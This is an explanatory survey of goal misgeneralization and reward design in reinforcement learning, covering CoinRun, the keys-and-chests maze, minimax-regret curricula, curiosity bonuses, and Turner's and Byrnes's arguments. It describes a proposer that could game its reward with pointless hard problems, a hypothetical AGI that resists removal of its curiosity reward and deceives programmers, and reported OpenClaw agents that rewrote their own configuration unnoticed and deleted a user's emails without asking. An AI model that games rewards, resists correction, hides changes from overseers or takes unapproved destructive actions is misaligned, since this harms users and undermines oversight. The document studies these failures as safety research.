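An outside checker can verify that an answer is correct, but not that the problem was worth solving. A proposer could write an unlimited number of programs that scramble a string of letters in 30 arbitrary steps. Each would run without errors and give the same output every time, and the solver would fail on most attempts, so the proposer would earn a high reward under the formula in *Absolute Zero*. The proposer in *Absolute Zero* evidently wrote more useful problems, since its solver got much better at mathematics.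 But Zhao and colleagues know this only because they tested the solver on problems that people had chosen.

The checker also scores only the final answer, so a correct solution gets full marks whatever reasoning the model wrote to reach it. Zhao and colleagues report occasional "uh-oh moments" during training, when Llama-3.1-8B produced worrying reasoning.

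## Whether the progress measure becomes the agent's goal

A progress measure normally affects an agent only during training. Once the developers freeze the network's weights, the agent acts on what it has learned, and deleting the code that computes the measure would not change its behaviour. In unfamiliar situations, that behaviour can differ from both the designer's task and the measure that trained it. An agent trained with a bonus for finding new rooms might do its task, keep looking for new rooms, or do something that coincided with finding new rooms during training, such as opening doors.

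*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent's goal by its behaviour. An agent has a goal in a given setting if it performs the corresponding task well there. Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent could do the intended task in a new setting, perhaps after a little extra tuning, but its behaviour there fits a different goal. The definition doesn't require the network to represent a goal or to want anything. It also excludes failures of capability, such as when one agent got stuck after Shah and colleagues turned its view upside down.

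### Coins and keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reported the first demonstrations of such misgeneralization in deep reinforcement learning. The researchers modified several Procgen games and rewarded the agents only for the task. In CoinRun, the agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before.

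Another of their games was a maze containing keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up one key and earns a reward, while picking up a key earns nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. The game shows the keys the agent is holding in the top right corner of the screen, and the agent sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to collect these pictures.

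### How a step towards the task becomes an end

Training did not reward the agent for picking up keys, but it did little to discourage it. Suppose a training maze has three keys and ten chests. A policy that collects every key and a policy that collects only the keys it needs both open three chests, because all three keys are needed. The two policies differ in a maze with ten keys and three chests. If each of the seven extra keys takes ten steps to fetch, collecting them all before opening the last chest delays that chest by 70 steps, which cuts its value by about half at a discount factor of 0.99.

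The learning algorithm may also favour the wrong policy. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn substitutes that are simpler than the intended goal or occur more often. In their experiments, the agent learned from the errors in its value estimates, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s). Suppose the agent estimates a return of 1 before picking up a key and 1.8 afterwards. The key itself earns no reward, but δ = 0 + 0.99 × 1.8 − 1 = 0.78, so training makes picking up keys more likely. The algorithm normally credits useful steps this way. It will stop crediting useless keys only if the value estimate depends on how many chests are left, but the agent rarely had spare keys in training.

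The value estimate and the policy can also learn different substitutes for the intended goal. In CoinRun, the estimate was highest at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through the wall each of the 114 times it got there, although the estimate was highest just before it. Someone who looked only at the value estimate would have predicted that the agent would stop.

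Shah and colleagues found a similar problem in a game where the agent gains a point for each apple and loses one for each collision with a monster, and shields protect it. They trained an agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, so it collected fewer apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps did not have this problem, because they had practised in worlds without monsters.

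A designer can also cause such behaviour by rewarding the intermediate step directly. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) analyse a world with three states. The agent waits in an ordinary state until it gets a chance to enter an unpleasant intermediate state, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can move on to a prize, which sends it back to the ordinary state. Suppose the prize is worth 20 points and the wait averages 100 steps. Each loop then yields 19 points over an average of 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step.

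Suppose the designer gives the intermediate state a small positive reward because it leads to the prize. If that reward is more than about 0.2, or 1% of the prize, the best policy under the new reward is to stay in the intermediate state forever. The agent then loses a point at every step by the original measure, which is the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues expect this problem where the agent can rarely reach the prize but can easily stay in, or return to, an intermediate state.

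They also show that a standard way of learning rewards from human choices can create this problem, because people often prefer a situation for what it will lead to. Motif's reward for opening doors is a similar case, though its penalty for repeats limited the damage.

An agent that stays at a rewarded step can look just like one that hoards keys. But the first is doing what its reward encourages, so the designer has to correct the reward. The key-collecting agent had a correct reward and needed different training situations.

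### Practising where the goals come apart

In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. But a designer who doesn't know which substitute goal the agent will learn may not know which levels to add. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) studied whether a curriculum that selects high-regret levels can find them.

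They call a level distinguishing if a policy can pursue the substitute goal perfectly there and still do much worse than possible on the true one. Let α be the share of such levels in training, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. Since training rarely finds the best policy, let ε be how far short of the best it may stop. They prove two results:

- If training maximises the average return and α is no larger than ε, some policy is good enough in training but pursues the substitute goal after deployment.
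- If training minimises the largest regret to within ε, every policy it can produce comes within ε of the best average return on any mix of the possible levels.

Suppose a mouse has to find cheese in a maze, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of levels. A mouse that always goes to that corner has an average return at most 0.01 below the best possible, so training that stops within 0.02 of the best return may produce such a mouse. A teacher that maximises regret would show this mouse only the other 1% of levels, where it can lose nearly all of the return.

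The guarantee depends on the assumption that the agent sees the whole level. Some policy is then optimal on every level and has no regret on any of them. A policy that performs within ε of that optimum has a regret of at most ε on each level, and therefore on any mix of levels. If the agent can't see the whole level, the guarantee is weaker because some regret may be unavoidable, as in the identical T-mazes that caused regret stagnation.

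The proof also assumes that the designer can train the agent on distinguishing levels and that the reward is correct on those levels. The first result shows only that goal misgeneralization is possible, because it doesn't model which policies a network tends to learn.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three kinds of maze, one with cheese usually in the corner, one with cheese usually on a dish, and one with keys and chests. They varied α, the share of distinguishing levels, from 0.001% to 10%. With randomly chosen levels, agents needed about 10% distinguishing levels to learn the right goal in the corner and key mazes, and about 1% in the dish maze. In the corner maze, every regret-based method succeeded with 1%. One of these methods, ACCEL, edits levels as well as replaying them. When it used exact regret from a program that solved each maze, it worked well in all three environments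 even at 0.001%.

However, designers usually have to estimate regret, and when ACCEL used an estimate in the key mazes, it did worse than random selection. The estimate was the agent's best return so far on a level minus its recent average. Suppose a level has three chests among ten keys, and the agent has never opened more than one chest and averages 0.8. Its true regret is 2.2, but the estimate is only 0.2, so the teacher prioritizes other levels. In the main experiments, the methods also needed a distinguishing level to appear at least once. ACCEL could avoid this requirement only if its edits could turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one.

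The remedy also makes the agent pursue its training reward, even if that reward doesn't match the designer's task. If the reward is a flawed progress measure, a policy with low regret will pursue that measure in new situations too. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in rare situations. A teacher that selects for high regret could therefore find those situations and train the agent to exploit the errors.

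### Whether curiosity would outlast its purpose

Steven Byrnes raises a larger worry in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, an online series first published in 2022, about a hypothetical artificial general intelligence (AGI) that learns as he believes the brain does. One part of it learns from scratch, and another, written by programmers, supplies rewards. In *Two subsystems*, Byrnes argues that such a system would need a reward for curiosity early on, when it knows nothing about the world or itself. In *The technical alignment problem*, he argues that this reward is dangerous because an AGI could sacrifice things people care about more to satisfy its curiosity. His extreme example is an AGI so curious about the digits of π that it wipes out humanity and covers the Earth with computers to calculate more of them.

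A curiosity reward may not always be necessary, since Go-Explore succeeded at Montezuma's Revenge without one. A language model starts reinforcement learning with knowledge from its training text, so the argument about an agent that starts with no knowledge doesn't directly apply to it. Byrnes treats language models as a different class of system.

Byrnes also thinks programmers could probably switch off the curiosity reward once the AGI was capable enough. An AGI trying to invent a better solar cell would still look for new information, because it would have learned that this helps. Removing the reward should eventually make it more capable, since it would stop exploring for no purpose. But programmers might have to find the right moment by trial and error, with systems that might be trying to deceive them. Byrnes argues that an agent with almost any long-term goal has a reason to prevent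 changes to that goal. A sufficiently capable AGI that valued satisfying its curiosity might therefore resist the removal of its curiosity reward.

### Reward as a training signal

Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, disputes the assumption that a trained agent will mainly want its reward. The essay concerns policy-gradient methods without a world model, which include the algorithm in Langosco and colleagues' experiments. In their basic form, these methods change the weights after an action a in state s according to

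change in weights ∝ A · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and the gradient ∇ is the direction to change the weights to make that action more likely. The advantage A is how much better the outcome was than expected. Reward affects the size and sign of the change through A, but the policy doesn't need to receive the reward as an input or predict it.

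Turner gives the example of an agent that earns a reward for putting rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever led it to recognise the rubbish, pick it up and drop it in the bin. If the agent wasn't acting on predictions about reward, training doesn't strengthen that kind of reasoning. Turner also points out that selecting agents for high reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. For example, if the goal is the only red object, agents that seek red objects do as well as agents that seek reward.

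One of Shah and colleagues' examples fits this view. An agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following the bot even though it could observe that its own reward was negative.

Turner accepts that agents may come to value reward to some extent, and that an agent explicitly designed to maximise reward will do so. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, reports that the writer gwern disagreed with Turner and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Reward is most clearly the target when an agent predicts the future bonus from each plan and chooses the plan with the highest prediction, because the predicted measure then directly controls what the agent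 does.

Even if Turner is right about policy-gradient agents, that offers only limited reassurance about curiosity. An agent trained on surprise might never want surprise as such, but it could learn to value things that used to produce surprise, such as opening doors or changing the channel. The keys-and-chests agent learned this kind of substitute even without a bonus.

### Switching off the bonus

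The effect of switching off the bonus depends on whether training continues. If the weights are already frozen, switching it off changes nothing. If training continues with β = 0, the task reward can remove a habit only when the habit lowers the agent's discounted return. Suppose an agent has learned to open every side door, which adds five steps to a 50-step route. At a discount factor of 0.99, this reduces the value of reaching the goal by about 5%, so further training gives the agent some incentive to stop. But if the remaining training levels have no side doors, the habit may persist unnoticed until the agent reaches a level that has them.

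The bonus can interfere through shared weights even with a separate policy trained only on the task reward, as happened in Never Give Up. That result doesn't show which of the bonus's effects would remain if the researchers removed it and continued training.

Langosco, Shah, Abdel Sadek and their colleagues didn't test this either, because their main experiments used task rewards without a curiosity bonus. A direct test would train two groups of agents on the same task, giving one group a curiosity bonus at first, then remove the bonus and keep training until both groups scored equally well. It would then put the agents in new places where exploring could not help with the task. If the agents that had once received the bonus explored more, this would suggest that exploring had become a goal in itself.

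### Claims about open-ended systems

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) distinguishes what the designer wants, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. It argues that open-ended search is harder to control than ordinary training because its rewards are only a guess about what will eventually produce good results. Evolution, for example, favoured survival and reproduction but produced people who use birth control. The experiments with coins and keys show that agents can end up with the wrong goal even when the reward directly and correctly describes the task, but they don't show whether indirect rewards make this more common.

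Ecoffet and colleagues also see a benefit in such differences. If people tried only to have as many descendants as possible, much of what they value, including art, justice and love, would disappear. A designer who uses novelty only to produce an intelligent agent might likewise prefer one that develops other goals. But those goals would not necessarily be good. Ecoffet and colleagues make few firm recommendations and instead propose experiments, such as copying an open-ended system partway through a run and seeing how far the copies diverge.

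Sheth and colleagues make stronger claims in the 2026 version of their position paper, arguing that the novelty condition in their definition makes open-ended systems inherently unpredictable. But that condition concerns an observer who stops learning, and the definition also requires learnability. Predicting whether a system will be safe also doesn't necessarily require predicting exactly what it will produce, just as someone who can't guess a chess program's next move can still be confident that it will be legal.

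The experiments bear more directly on another of their claims, that a system judged safe at one time may not stay safe as it changes. The agent with the shields did well until it changed its own situation by destroying the monsters. In another experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent that never stopped learning earned rewards by chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. As it got better at chopping, it usually cut down every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time before learning to leave some standing. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent still wiped out the trees and could never recover.

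Sheth and colleagues cite a reported case in which OpenClaw, an agent built on a language model, scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file. Nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. This differs from goal misgeneralization because the written instructions changed, not just the situation. In another reported case, an OpenClaw agent deleted a user's emails after the software that shortened its working memory dropped an instruction to ask first. Neither case shows that the underlying model had learned the wrong goal.

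They also argue that open-ended systems need guidance that changes as the systems do. Results from Abdel Sadek and colleagues offer some support, since a teacher that kept adapting the levels usually prevented goal misgeneralization better than a fixed mix of levels. But their guarantee covers only a set of possible levels the designer specified in advance, and an open-ended system may create situations outside it.
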